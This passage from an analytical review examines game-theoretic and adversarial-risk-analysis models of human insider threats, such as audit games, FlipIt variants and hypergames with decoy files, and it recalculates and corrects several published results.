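| First defence | Not blocked, preprint | Not blocked, recalculated | Overall, preprint | Overall, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | −36.04 | −41.2 | −7.2 | −8.2 |
| Training | −22.54 | −60.65 | 14.4 | −1.3 |
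| Random audits | −192.46 | −98.2 | −107.6 | −46.3 |

A different forecast cannot explain the preprint's values. The worst possible result for random audits when nobody blocks the attack is −62.5 − 50 = −112.5, well above the preprint's −192.46. The values for the other two defences are higher than any forecast could make them. The preprint's results for the intuitive forecast do follow from its inputs: −12.0 for anomaly detection, about 0 for training and −51.9 for audits.

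Training remains the best choice after the correction, though its lead over anomaly detection shrinks from about 22 points to 7. An administrator who trusted the culture model and its other inputs would not need to forecast the attack size, because training is the best choice in this model under any forecast. Its overall value ranges from −6.5 if every attack is small to 6.4 if every attack is large, while the range for anomaly detection is −12.6 to −7.7.

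She would need to be more careful about estimating the chance of a good culture. If that chance under training were 60% instead of 70%, training and anomaly detection would be almost level under the simulated forecast. Staff surveys could at least help her estimate it.

The error matters more when the administrator isn't sure which model applies. The preprint gives the first model a probability of 0.3 and the culture model 0.7, and averages their results. It gets −2.4 for anomaly detection, 6.9 for training and −89.8 for audits, so it recommends training. With the corrected values, the averages are

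- anomaly detection: 0.3 × 8.8 + 0.7 × (−8.2) ≈ −3.1
- training: 0.3 × (−10.65) + 0.7 × (−1.3) ≈ −4.1
- random audits: 0.3 × (−48.2) + 0.7 × (−46.3) ≈ −46.9

Anomaly detection now comes out ahead, which reverses the preprint's advice. (One of the preprint's intermediate tables leaves out the 25 points for the minor upgrade. Leaving them out of the culture model altogether would widen the lead of anomaly detection to almost 5 points.)

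A lead of one point is too small to act on. Training would again be the better option if the administrator valued its cost at −59 instead of −60, or if she gave the culture model a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.7. Probably no one could defend either judgement that precisely.

### Testing the advice

The February 2019 draft of Joshi and colleagues' paper used the same defences, attack sizes and intuitive forecasts, but it had different payoffs for the organisation and no identification step. Training again had the highest expected utility under the intuitive forecasts, at −29. In the simulation, however, random audits ranked first at −34.6, ahead of anomaly detection at −36.1 and training at −39.1. Audits also ranked first when the draft's two models were averaged.

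In the preprint, audits come last by a wide margin, mainly because the administrator now values identifying the insider and expects audits to identify him only 10% of the time. Across the two versions, each of the three defences came out best at least once. An organisation would therefore need good reasons for its payoffs before spending money based on the result. The changes in ranking don't show that ARA is unsound, since different payoffs ought to be able to change the advice.

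Joshi and colleagues say that an analysis of how errors in the elicited utilities and probabilities affect the recommended defence is necessary but still undeveloped for ARA. In their cybersecurity framework, Rios Insua and colleagues say that testing the inputs is especially important when the best options are close together and many inputs are matters of judgement. The data-security example meets both conditions.

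Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues had already outlined how to do this in *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2016). They propose replacing the single description of the attacker with a class of plausible ones. The analyst works out the forecast and the best defence for each. She then calculates the regret of her planned defence, meaning how much less expected utility it gives than the best defence against that attacker. If the regret is always small, she can go ahead with the planned defence.

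If it isn't, she should look for more information about the attacker, since more simulations typically won't help. If she can't get any more information, she can choose the defence whose largest possible regret is smallest. Ríos Insua and colleagues add that she should then report the decision with a warning that it is not robust.

Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this kind in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*. An organisation chooses among ten security protocols: no extra protection, eight levels of increasing strength, and a safe but cumbersome protocol. A hacker sees the choice and decides whether to attack. If the organisation knows his goals and beliefs exactly, level 8 is best because it is the cheapest protocol that deters him.

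They then varied the hacker's appetite for risk and his chances of success 10,000 times. Level 8 was the best choice in only 25% of cases, while the cumbersome protocol was best in 42% and level 7 in 16%. In the worst case, choosing level 8 gave up 42.5% of the best achievable expected utility. An organisation that is certain about its attacker and buys just enough protection to deter him can therefore lose a lot if it has misjudged him.

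The ARA solution was the cumbersome protocol, and it stayed the best choice when Ekin and colleagues made the organisation much less certain about how the hacker saw his chances. This is encouraging, but the test kept the same average estimates and only widened the uncertainty around them. In the data-security example the averages are doubtful because they describe an insider who prefers to fail, and widening the distributions would not fix that.

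The regret test is easy to apply to the data-security example, because the insider's goals and beliefs affect the administrator only through the size of the attack. She can therefore consider every possible forecast instead of a sample of insiders. The table shows the largest regret for each of the two leading defences, keeping all her other inputs fixed. (Random audits are worse than both under every forecast.)

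| Model | Largest regret from anomaly detection | Largest regret from training |
|---|---|---|
| First model only | 21 | 35 |
| Culture model only | 19 | 0 |
| Average of the two, weighted 0.3 and 0.7 | 19.6 | 9.7 |

An administrator who uses the weighted average and wants to limit her regret should choose training. The preprint also recommended training, although its own forecast narrowly favours anomaly detection once the arithmetic is corrected. If she believes colleagues have no chance to block an attack, she should choose anomaly detection.

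Another way to test a defence is to keep it fixed and change how the attacker makes decisions. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) does this for a defence designed against attackers who make logit errors, as in a quantal response model. When the errors followed a different distribution, the defence still did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker. The paper also covers an attacker who usually makes the best choice but sometimes picks at random.

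With an insider like that, anomaly detection would still come out ahead in the first model no matter how often he chose at random. But in the weighted average, training would overtake it if he chose at random one time in five and followed the simulated forecast otherwise.

The administrator would probably learn more by finding out whether her staff notice and report suspicious behaviour than by refining her estimates of what the insider wants. The answer affects both the probability she should give the culture model and the blocking rates within it. She can also ask her staff about this, but she cannot question an insider she has not identified.

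## One attacker or several

Most organisations have many people with access, some of whom have partners outside. According to Joshi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues acknowledged this when they built the insider game. They still combined all the attackers into one player and all the defenders into another, because a game with more players is hard to solve. Joshi and colleagues offer a better justification, arguing that attackers who work as a team amount to a single player and that an analyst can model independent attackers one at a time.

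### Where merging works and where it fails

Treating a team with a shared aim as a single attacker lets a model include attacks that no member could carry out alone. Many organisations separate duties so that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. Two employees acting together can defeat this control, but a model that considers each employee separately would show it working perfectly.

An insider who sells code and the outsider who buys it have conflicting aims. Peter Williams wanted a high price for Trenchant's code, and his broker presumably wanted a low one. An administrator can use that conflict, for example by raising the insider's risk until he asks for more than the outsider will pay. A two-player model cannot represent this defence because it treats the insider and outsider as one attacker, which leaves out the negotiation between them.

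Modelling independent attackers one at a time fails if the defender cannot audit all of them at their equilibrium rates. Suppose four employees each play the audit game separately. The equilibrium audit rate is 31.25% for each, so the administrator needs an average of 1.25 audits per round. If she has time for only one and divides her audits equally, she audits each employee 25% of the time. All four then steal at every opportunity, and the organisation loses 5 per round instead of 1.25. Auditing only three of them does not help, because the extra loss from the fourth exactly cancels the saving.

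Careless employees are a problem for both halves of the argument. An employee who clicks on a phishing link is not working with the thief, but he also has no goals of his own to model. Joshi and colleagues accept that different types of attacker can turn the problem into a game with more than two players.

The third player may also be a victim. In their February 2019 draft, Joshi and colleagues mention insiders who use their position to abuse patients or students. An organisation that cares mostly about its reputation may not want what the victim wants, so merging the two into one defender would hide that conflict.

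### Insiders who compete to sell

*Dynamic Defense Strategy against Advanced Persistent Threat with Insiders*, by Hu, Li and colleagues, models several insiders who sell information to the same attacker. An advanced persistent threat is a long, hidden and well-funded attack, such as a government's effort to stay inside a company's network for years. The model is a differential game, in which the players adjust their actions continuously and the state of the system changes in response.

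The game has two layers. In the first, the attacker takes over secure parts of the system at a rate *a* and the defender recaptures compromised parts at a rate *d*. If both rates stay constant, the defender ends up holding a share *d*/(*a* + *d*) of the system. In the main example, the defender works at her maximum rate of 1 and the attacker at 0.2, so she holds about 83%.

The second layer is a market. A faster attack needs more inside information, and *A* is the price the attacker would pay if almost none were for sale. Each unit that any insider sells lowers the price by 1. An insider who sells *u* units runs a risk of detection that costs him *cu* + *u*²/2, so each further unit is more dangerous than the last. If prices adjust immediately and there are *N* insiders, each of them sells

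*u* = (*A* − *c*) / (*N* + 2).

In the example *A* is 20 and *c* is 10, so each of two insiders sells 2.5 units. (If prices adjust slowly, each sells somewhat more, because his own sales take longer to depress the price.)

The formula makes it possible to test the merging argument directly. If the insiders acted as one player, each bearing his own risk but all maximising their joint profit, they would hold back to keep the price up. Each would sell (*A* − *c*)/(2*N* + 1), and the totals would be:

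| Number of insiders | Total sold when they compete | Total sold when they act as one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 4.8 |

An analyst who modeled ten rival sellers as one would therefore underestimate the leak by more than two fifths. She would also underestimate the effect of monitoring, because raising *c* by 1 cuts total sales by 0.83 units if the ten compete but by only 0.48 if they act as one.

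These numbers depend on treating secrets as a commodity like wheat, where a buyer can use each additional unit. If two insiders copy the same source code, the buyer has little use for the second copy, and the insiders might undercut each other until neither earned much more than enough to justify his risk.

The two layers are also connected in only one direction. Hu and colleagues write that inside information can lower the cost of an attack, but the attacker's cost formula does not include it. The attacker therefore gets the same 17% of the system whether he has ten informants or none, and the model cannot be used to estimate the value of the leak. More recent work on such games includes *Mitigating Insider-Facilitated Advanced Persistent Threat* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a three-player differential game.

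### FlipIt

Most of the other games with an outside attacker build on FlipIt, which researchers at RSA Laboratories devised after attackers broke into RSA in 2011. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game of "stealthy takeover" in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, such as resetting the password or stealing it again, but each move reduces that player's payoff. Neither can see who controls the resource without moving.

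In the version that matters here, both players move at regular intervals but start at a random time. Let *d* be the number of moves the defender makes per day and *a* the number the attacker makes. The share of time for which the defender holds the resource is

*x* = 1 − *a*/(2*d*) if she moves at least as often as he does, and

*x* = *d*/(2*a*) if she moves less often.

Suppose the defender resets the password every 10 days and the attacker steals it every 25 days. The chance of a theft between one reset and the next is 40%. The theft is equally likely to happen at any point in those 10 days, so the attacker keeps the password for an average of 5 days before the next reset. He therefore holds it 20% of the time and the defender holds it 80%. If they swapped schedules, the attacker would hold it 80% of the time.

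Each player wants control for a large share of the time, but every move reduces the mover's payoff. Suppose a reset takes *m* days of control off the defender's payoff and a theft takes *n* days off the attacker's. If the defender has control for a share *x* of the time and makes *d* resets a day, and the attacker makes *a* thefts a day, her payoff is *x* − *md* and his is 1 − *x* − *na*. FlipIt is not a zero-sum game, because the payoffs add up to 1 − *md* − *na*, which falls when either player moves more often.

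With *m* = 2 and *n* = 5, the schedules in the example are an equilibrium. A theft gains the attacker 5 days of control on average and costs him 5, so he cannot profit by moving more or less often. In general, the player whose moves cost less acts just often enough to remove the other's profit. If the defender's moves cost less, she resets 1/(2*n*) times a day and her payoff is 1 − *m*/*n*, which is 0.6 in the example. If the attacker's moves cost less, her payoff is zero, however valuable the resource.

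### Selling information to an outside attacker

*Stealthy attacks meets insider threats* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2015) adds an insider who sells information to the FlipIt attacker. The defender moves first, and the insider and attacker respond under one of two trading arrangements. The solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy remains the best one at every later point in the game. Such an insider always leaves the defender worse off.

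FlipIt's formulas can be used to calculate how much an insider's information harms the defender and how much the attacker would pay for it. Suppose the information halves the attacker's cost of stealing the password in the example, from 5 days to 2.5. If the defender does not know this, she continues to reset the password every 10 days, and the attacker does best by stealing it about every 7 days. The defender then controls the password 35% of the time instead of 80%. The attacker's payoff rises from zero to 0.29, which is the most he would pay for the information.

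If the defender knows about the sale, she resets every 5 days in the new equilibrium. Her payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but the attacker earns nothing, even before paying the insider. The information is valuable to him only while she is unaware of the sale. A defender who visibly plans as if her secrets have leaked therefore makes them harder to sell, though the extra resets lower her own payoff.

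Liu and Wang (2021), in *FlipIt Game Model-Based Defense Strategy Against Cyberattacks on SCADA Systems*, reach a similar conclusion for industrial control systems. (They are not the Liu and Wang of the insider game.) In ordinary FlipIt a move succeeds immediately, but in their model an attack takes time and passes through several steps. In one example, an attack on a database has four steps, and an insider who explains how the database is organised lets the attacker skip the first two. In their case studies, this help raised the attacker's payoff and made it worthwhile for the defender to act more often. If she acted often enough, the attacker gave up.

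### An insider who can choose sides

An employee might refuse an attacker's offer and quietly protect the target instead, especially if he would lose money when his employer did. Feng, Zheng and colleagues give the insider this choice in *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*.

In one model, the attacker learns of a password reset only after a delay, called the awareness time, for example when the stolen password stops working. The insider can shorten this delay by tipping off the attacker, who pays him, or lengthen it by putting extra effort into defence. The defender leaves random gaps between resets because the attacker could predict a regular schedule. The gaps follow an exponential distribution, so the expected wait for the next reset is the same however long ago the last one was.

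Feng and colleagues conclude that the attacker gives up if the average gap between resets is shorter than the average awareness time plus the time he must hold control to make an attack worthwhile. If those times are 10 days and one day, resets less than 11 days apart would keep him out.

That conclusion is wrong, and an organisation that followed it would be badly exposed. Feng and colleagues subtract the average awareness time from the average gap between resets, but the attacker acts only in gaps that last long enough for him to notice the reset. When he notices one, he can still expect 11 days until the next, because the remaining time doesn't depend on how long ago the last reset was. Attacking reduces his payoff by only one day's worth of control, so he would attack. To keep him out, the defender would have to reset about once a day.

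The error also means that, in the published solution, a helpful insider can sometimes delay the attacker so much that he gives up. With the correct average, the insider cannot do this, because the awareness time does not change what an attack is worth once the attacker has noticed the reset. The insider can only reduce the number of gaps in which the attacker notices the reset.

Feng and colleagues find that powerful insiders tend to help the defender and weak ones tend to help the attacker. This still holds after the correction, at least for resets every 20 days on average and the prices in their comparison. Without an insider, the attacker holds the resource 67% of the time. An insider with a power of 0.8 prefers to help the defender, and the attacker's share falls to 29%. An insider with a power of 0.2 prefers to sell to the attacker, whose share rises to 71%. At the model's fixed price,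 though, the attacker should refuse the weak insider's offer, because he would pay more than twice what the information is worth to him.

The result is probably a poor guide to real managers. "Power" in this game is a single number that sets both how far the insider can change the awareness time and what share of the organisation's revenue he receives. Powerful insiders are loyal in the model because they receive a larger share. Williams ran Trenchant and still sold its code. Feng and colleagues advise organisations to stop attackers from recruiting their less powerful members. A more careful reading is that the risky employees are those with a lot of access and little stake in the organisation, some of whom are senior.

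They also find that the defender always does better when she knows there is an insider. If she wrongly believes there is one, she resets less often because she expects help, and loses more to the attacker. When she is unsure, they recommend resetting slightly more often than she would against the attacker alone.

### Careless and malicious insiders

Chen and colleagues advise defending more actively against careless insiders than against malicious ones. This advice seems backwards, and it results from the cost formulas.

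The takeover and recapture rates are the same as in Hu and colleagues' model, so the organisation again holds a share *x* = *d*/(*a* + *d*) in the long run. A malicious insider sells information that lowers the attacker's risk of detection. A careless insider leaks information but does not deal with the attacker, so the attacker ignores this insider when planning.

Malicious and careless insiders respond to the same incentives. Chen and colleagues propose a "risk budget", which rewards employees for prudence and penalises them for risky behaviour, so that even a careless employee weighs the consequences. If *x* is the fraction of its resources the organisation holds and *q* is the strength of the penalty, the insider leaks everything when *x*² − *q* is above 1/2 and nothing when it is below. With no penalty, he leaks only if *x* is more than about 71%. A penalty above 1/2 always stops him.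 Chen and colleagues suggest raising the penalty for malicious insiders with decoy files and networks that make theft easier to detect, and for careless ones with training and stricter discipline.

The difference in defence arises from the attacker's payments to the insider. In the model, he pays in proportion to the square of the share he has not yet captured, so buying information gives him a reason to attack harder. The defender's costs are proportional to the square of the share she has lost, so a harder attack makes defending more expensive, and her best response is to defend less. She does less against the malicious insider because she is losing, not because he requires less defence.

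The recommendation also applies less widely than it sounds. With the settings in Chen and colleagues' numerical example and an insider whose type the defender knows, her equilibrium rate differs between the two types only if the attacker's cost weight is between 95% and 100% of hers. If his weight is higher than that, she defends at the full rate against both. If it is lower, she defends at 0.2 against both. (The width of the band depends on one setting, the attacker's detection risk, which is 0.95. A lower risk would widen it.)

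Inside the band, she defends at the full rate against a careless insider, and the attacker holds about 18% of the resource. Against a malicious insider, she defends at a rate of 0.2 and the attacker holds 83%. The second outcome is also an equilibrium with a careless insider, so even here the advice depends on which equilibrium the players reach. This result therefore doesn't justify an organisation reducing its defences because it suspects a spy.

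### When the defender does not know the insider's type

Two of the same researchers later worked on BG-FlipIn, which adds an insider of unknown type to FlipIt. Jiao and colleagues allow him to be malicious, careless or corrupt, with probabilities that all the players know. The insider takes or leaks a share *g* of what the organisation holds, up to some maximum, which reduces the defender's payoff to *x*(1 − *g*) − *md*. This model has no risk budget, so incentives no longer affect the careless insider.

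In the FlipIt example, where a reset costs 2 and a theft costs 5, the defender still resets the password every 10 days when an insider leaks half of what the organisation holds, because that rate depends only on what a theft costs the attacker. But the attacker now steals the password every 12.5 days instead of every 25, since the defender has less reason to protect a resource that is leaking anyway. The defender's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.1. If the insider leaked more than 60%, frequent resets would no longer be worth their cost. The defender would then reset the password less often than the attacker steals it, and would only break even.

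A malicious insider is different because he reacts to how well the defender is doing, and steals only when *x* is greater than his cost *c*. Because of this, Jiao and colleagues find the surprising result that a defender can be better off when her own moves cost more.

Suppose that *c* is 0.9, the insider can take at most a quarter of the resource, and a theft still costs the outside attacker 5. If a reset costs 1.1, the defender holds the resource 89% of the time and has a payoff of 0.78, and the insider does not find stealing worthwhile. If a reset costs only 0.5, the defender holds the resource more than 90% of the time, but the insider starts to steal and the defender's payoff falls to 0.65.

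Jiao and colleagues explain this with general deterrence theory, but the insider in the example holds back because an outsider has already taken too much, not because he fears punishment. That makes little sense for data, which an insider can copy even if someone else already has. They suggest that a defender facing a malicious insider with high costs should choose a ratio of attack to defence costs that is just enough to deter him. In practice, she would do better to raise the insider's costs than to accept expensive defences of her own.

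When the type is unknown, BG-FlipIn has the insider choose a single *g* for all three types. He takes the maximum if

*P*(malicious) × (*x* − *c*) + *P*(corrupt) × (*r* − *c*) > 0,

where *r* is the outsider's rate of pay. The careless type does not appear, and Jiao and colleagues prove that its probability has no effect on the equilibrium or on the defender's payoff.

This follows from an odd assumption, since a real insider knows whether someone has bribed him. If each type of insider chose separately, the corrupt one would always sell the maximum and the careless one would leak some amount by accident. The defender's expected loss would then depend on how common carelessness is, and if it were common enough, frequent resets might not be worthwhile.

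The 2025 preprint also has a wrong sign in one of its equilibrium conditions, which covers a defender who moves faster than the attacker. As written, the condition implies that the insider is more likely to stay honest the more likely he is to be corrupt, even though a corrupt insider always gains by selling. With the sign corrected, the insider never stays honest against such a defender in the range of costs that Jiao and colleagues focus on when the insider's type is unknown.

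The mistake undermines their first simulation, which compares a "Bayesian strategy" that allows for all three types with strategies designed for one type. They find that the Bayesian strategy always gives the defender a higher payoff. But the strategy assumes there that the insider takes nothing, although with the chosen numbers he would gain by taking the maximum of 75%.

The defender's move rate is also 0.5 under every strategy in the comparison. Only the attacker's rate differs. It is 0.1 when the players use the Bayesian strategies and 0.4 when they use those for a malicious or corrupt insider. The defender does better with the Bayesian strategies because the simulation pairs her with a slower attacker, and she cannot choose the attacker's rate.

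Jiao and colleagues published a journal version in September 2026 with a third application, and that version is the one to check before using the equilibrium conditions. Their broader claim, that a defender can act consistently without identifying the insider's type, holds for a fast defender if the leak is not too large, because her best rate is then the same for every type.

### How often insiders have partners

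To choose among these models, an organisation would want to know how often insiders act alone, with colleagues or for an outsider. The survey figures that the game theorists cite do not show this, because they give only insiders' share of all incidents. Hu and colleagues quote the 2013 US State of Cybercrime Survey, which attributed 23% of electronic crime events to insiders. Feng and colleagues quote the 2014 edition, in which 28% of events were known or suspected to be the work of insiders.

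Case files are more promising, because an investigator can record who else took part. The CERT Program at Carnegie Mellon University has analysed hundreds of computer crimes by insiders. In *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues examine 35 thefts in detail. Even if those 35 were a random sample and half involved an accomplice, the true share of thefts involving one could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

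They are not a random sample either, since researchers can study only discovered thefts. An accomplice can help hide a theft but can also expose it. If Williams had kept Trenchant's code for himself instead of selling it to a broker, the company might never have noticed, and the case would be missing from any count of insiders who act alone.

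## What each side must know about the other

To find an equilibrium, an analyst must know both players' payoffs and assume that the players know them too. Joshi and colleagues object that in Liu and colleagues' insider game, the organisation and the insider know each other's beliefs and preferences completely, which real opponents rarely do.

In the audit game, the administrator needs to know the insider's payoffs to decide how often to audit. Suppose the payoffs are no longer exact opposites. The insider gains 5 from an unaudited theft, gains nothing from waiting, and loses *L* if an audit catches him. He is indifferent between stealing and waiting when the audit rate is 5/(5 + *L*), which is 33% if *L* is 10 and 71% if *L* is 2. Only he knows *L*, because it depends on how much he fears being caught. If the administrator assumes that *L* is 10 when it is really 2, she audits a third of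 the time and he steals at every opportunity.

Myerson (1992) defends common knowledge by deriving it from the assumption that players are intelligent, meaning that they know at least as much about the game as the social scientist studying it. This is reasonable for what an insider knows about his employer, since he may understand the defences better than any consultant. It is less reasonable for what the employer knows about the insider, because an analyst who has guessed an employee's debts and grudges has no reason to think that the administrator knows them.

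An attacker who moves second, after seeing the defence, does not need to know the defender's payoffs, as Banks and colleagues point out, though the defender still needs to know the attacker's.

A zero-sum model removes that need as well, because its guarantee holds whatever the insider wants. But the guarantee depends on how accurately the administrator estimates the organisation's own losses. If an unaudited theft costs 8 instead of 5, auditing 31.25% of the time can leave her with an average loss of about 2.4, more than seven times the limit she expected. The guarantee is also wasteful if few employees would ever steal, and the zero-sum game does not account for how many would.

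### Employees of different types

John Harsanyi showed in 1967 how a game can include different kinds of opponent. In his Bayesian games, each player has a type, known only to them, that determines their payoffs and beliefs. A strategy specifies an action for each type. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, no type of any player can gain by changing only its own action. According to *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (2021), Harsanyi proved that such an equilibrium exists in finite games if the players share a prior that is common knowledge.

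Suppose a share *θ* of employees are potential thieves with the original audit-game payoffs, and the rest never steal. The administrator cannot tell them apart. An audit is worthwhile only if more than one opportunity in 16 ends in a theft. If *θ* is below 1/16, she does better not to audit at all, even though every thief then steals at every opportunity and the average loss per employee is 5*θ*. If *θ* is above 1/16, thieves have to hold back to keep her from auditing everyone. Each steals with probability 1/(16*θ*), and she audits 31.25% of the time, as in the original game.

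| Share of potential thieves | Audit rate | How often each thief steals | Average loss | Loss if she audits 31.25% of the time anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.3125 |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 10% | 31.25% | 62.5% | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 100% | 31.25% | 6.25% | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

Planning for the worst is wasteful only when thieves are rare. If 1% of employees are potential thieves, planning for the worst costs about six times as much as the Bayesian solution, but if more than one in 16 are, it costs nothing extra. This threshold falls as theft becomes more costly. If an unaudited theft cost 500 instead of 5, the threshold would be one in 511, so an organisation with very valuable secrets is less likely to waste audits by planning for the worst.

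The Bayesian solution still depends on the common prior. Suppose 10% of employees are potential thieves and the administrator knows this, but the thieves think she puts the figure at 5%. They therefore expect no audits and steal every time. If she knows about their mistake, she should audit everyone, and the organisation gains 0.10 on average. If the thieves instead expect constant audits, they wait, and she should never audit. With the same share of thieves, her best audit rate can be 0%, 31% or 100%, depending on what the thieves think she believes.

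Harsanyi's assumption that all players start with the same probabilities, called a common prior, removes this difficulty. BG-FlipIn makes the same assumption about its malicious, careless and corrupt insiders. Joshi and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic. They add that researchers have proposed ways to drop the common prior from Bayesian games, but that these have not been widely adopted.

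### Forecasting without a common prior

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) requires only the defender's own beliefs. Banks and colleagues show that ARA and the Bayesian game recommend the same defence when the insider can see the defence and moves last, provided that the analyst treats each imagined attacker as a type and the defender's probabilities as the prior. In the monitoring example, an administrator who thought the insider's penalty could be anything from 0 to 20 was in effect solving a Bayesian game with one type for each penalty. The insider did not have to know the administrator's probabilities, because he could see whether she had installed the monitoring.

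Bayesian equilibrium and adversarial risk analysis (ARA) can differ when the insider has to predict something, such as a secret audit or the organisation's response to a theft. In a Bayesian equilibrium, he correctly predicts how each type of administrator will respond. ARA allows him to be wrong, as the insider was about upgrades in the data-security example.

The disagreement is older than ARA. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) explored what happens to game theory if a player has subjective probabilities for what the others will do. Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that they were "throwing away an important piece of information", which is that the players are rational and expect each other to be.

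Banks and colleagues give conditions under which adversarial risk analysis (ARA) never recommends a dominated option, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. ARA also rules out any attack whose highest possible payoff to the attacker is below the lowest possible payoff of another attack. Neither rule helps in the audit game, where each action is sometimes the best.

Roger Myerson raised a more practical objection in 1991, which Wang (2011) quotes in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*. To predict the insider, the administrator may try to imagine herself in his position. But his choice depends on what he expects her to do, which is the question she started with. Myerson concluded that she would instead have to solve both players' problems together, as game theory does.

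Level-*k* reasoning stops this regress after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player does not think about the opponent at all, a level-1 player assumes that the opponent is at level 0, and so on. In the audit game, suppose that a level-0 player picks each action half the time:

| Administrator's level | What she expects the insider to do | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steal half the time, at random | Always audit |
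| 2 | Wait, because he expects random audits | Never audit |
| 3 | Wait, because he expects constant audits | Never audit |
| 4 | Steal, because he expects no audits | Always audit |
| 5 | Steal, because he expects no audits | Always audit |

The advice keeps switching, so thinking further does not bring her closer to an answer. Banks and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. That narrows the choice, but levels 1 and 2 still give her opposite recommendations.

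If the defender thinks the insider is equally likely to be at level 0, 1 or 2, she puts the chance of a theft at one in six, and her best response is to always audit. But an insider who noticed the constant audits would stop stealing, and she would then lose 1 on every audit. The equilibrium audit rate still works if the insider notices it, but ARA does not check whether the rate it recommends would.

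Someone using ARA could answer that the analyst should treat the audit rate as a visible defence if the insider will notice it. The administrator would then audit slightly more than 31.25% of the time, enough to make a thief with the original payoffs wait. This is a good answer, but the analyst has to think of it herself.

Wang ends the regress with another method, mirroring. The defender assumes that the attacker analyses her as she analyses him, and looks for forecasts of both players that are consistent with each other. Banks and colleagues report that in a two-person auction this gives the same result as a Bayes-Nash analysis. Using mirroring therefore means accepting much of Myerson's point, although all the beliefs in the calculation are the defender's. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* keeps level-*k* reasoning but combines it with robust optimisation, which looks for a choice that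 performs well across a range of possible inputs instead of averaging over them.

All of these methods need many judgements. Joshi and colleagues argue that ARA needs fewer than Bayesian game theory, because a simple game with *n* players requires *n* − 1 probability distributions instead of *n*(*n* − 1). This counts the forecast of each opponent as a single distribution, however many judgements went into it. Banks and colleagues' count is less favourable to ARA. They count four kinds of input for classical game theory (both players' utilities and both players' probabilities for the outcomes), five for a level-1 analysis and seven for a level-2 analysis. The classical count is lower partly because the theory treats the insider's utilities and probabilities as known.

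The defender's probabilities for the insider's actions may not have their usual meaning. *Assessing Strategic Risk* (Aumann and Dreze, 2004) argues that the standard definition of subjective probability, which relies on the bets a person would accept, fails for an opponent's choices. If the administrator could bet on a theft, she would have a reason to want one. An insider who knew this might act differently, so the bet could change the probability it was supposed to measure. The paper offers a different construction that avoids this problem, so defenders can still use ARA if they ask the questions carefully.

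### When the players see different games

In a hypergame, each player can have a different version of the game, which may leave out some of the opponent's options or get the opponent's preferences wrong. The analyst finds each player's best action in their own version, then works out what happens when the players take those actions.

Gutierrez, Almeshekah and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Deception In Information Security As A Hypergame*, apply this to an insider who wants to steal confidential data. In their ordinary game, the insider either searches the network or behaves normally, and the administrator either investigates or carries on with maintenance. The insider most prefers an undetected theft, followed by one that the administrator discovers afterwards, because he could leave the jurisdiction in time. He therefore searches the network regardless of what she does, and she investigates.

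They then give the administrator a new option, which is to plant bait such as a decoy file that sets off an alarm when someone opens it. The result depends on what the insider believes:

| What the insider believes | What the administrator does | What the insider does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no bait | Plants bait | Searches | She catches him |
| There is bait, and she thinks he is unaware of it | Plants bait | Behaves normally | No theft |
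| There is bait | Plants only signs of it, such as fake invoices | Behaves normally | No theft, at less expense |

The administrator sees the first two situations the same way, so she plants bait in both. The bait either catches the insider or deters him, so she does not need to know which belief he holds. The bluff is riskier because she gets the outcome she likes least if the insider sees through it and searches anyway.

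The second result is fragile because it is not a Nash equilibrium of the game the insider perceives. If he is not going to steal, the administrator would rather not plant bait, but without bait he would rather steal. This is the same cycle as in the audit game. Gutierrez and colleagues count the outcome as stable because their test also rules out any change that the other player could punish. The administrator keeps the bait because the insider would steal if she removed it. But he would first have to notice that it was gone, and good bait is hard to tell from real files.

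Hypergames require only a ranking of outcomes, which is much easier to elicit than utilities, but an administrator cannot use them to work out how much bait to plant or how long a bluff will last. Gutierrez and colleagues accept that beliefs change, for example when news of a caught insider spreads. A hypergame also assumes that the analyst knows what both players believe. An administrator who is unsure whether her insider knows about the bait has to assign a probability to it, so she needs a Bayesian game or ARA.

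### Learning from what the insider does

The defender could try to learn the insider's aims from his behaviour instead of guessing them in advance. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a method that does this and also corrects for the harm in *Game-Theoretic Learning-Based Mitigation of Insider Threats*. (This is a different Xu from the one who proposed the warning scheme.) They criticise most earlier models for assuming that the defender fully knows how the insider will behave.

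Their setting is a team of two who continuously control a shared system, such as two cars coordinating a lane change. Both members are supposed to minimise the same cost. The insider secretly minimises another one. With a single measured quantity *x*, such as the gap between the cars, and a single action *u*, his cost is the total over time of

*a*(*x* − *x*′)² + *ru*² + *ρ*(*u* − *u*\*)².

The first term is his private aim of bringing *x* to his preferred value *x*′, and the second is the effort he spends. The third, which Xu and colleagues call the disciplinary risk, penalises him for deviating from *u*\*, which is what a loyal team member would do. The higher an insider's *ρ*, the less he deviates and the harder he is to notice.

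The defender knows none of these numbers. But if the system is linear, the insider's best action follows a simple rule, *u* = −*Kx* − *k*. The defender assumes that he follows such a rule and estimates *K* and *k*. At each moment she compares how the system moves with how her current estimates predict it will move, adjusts the estimates to reduce the error, and recalculates her own best action.

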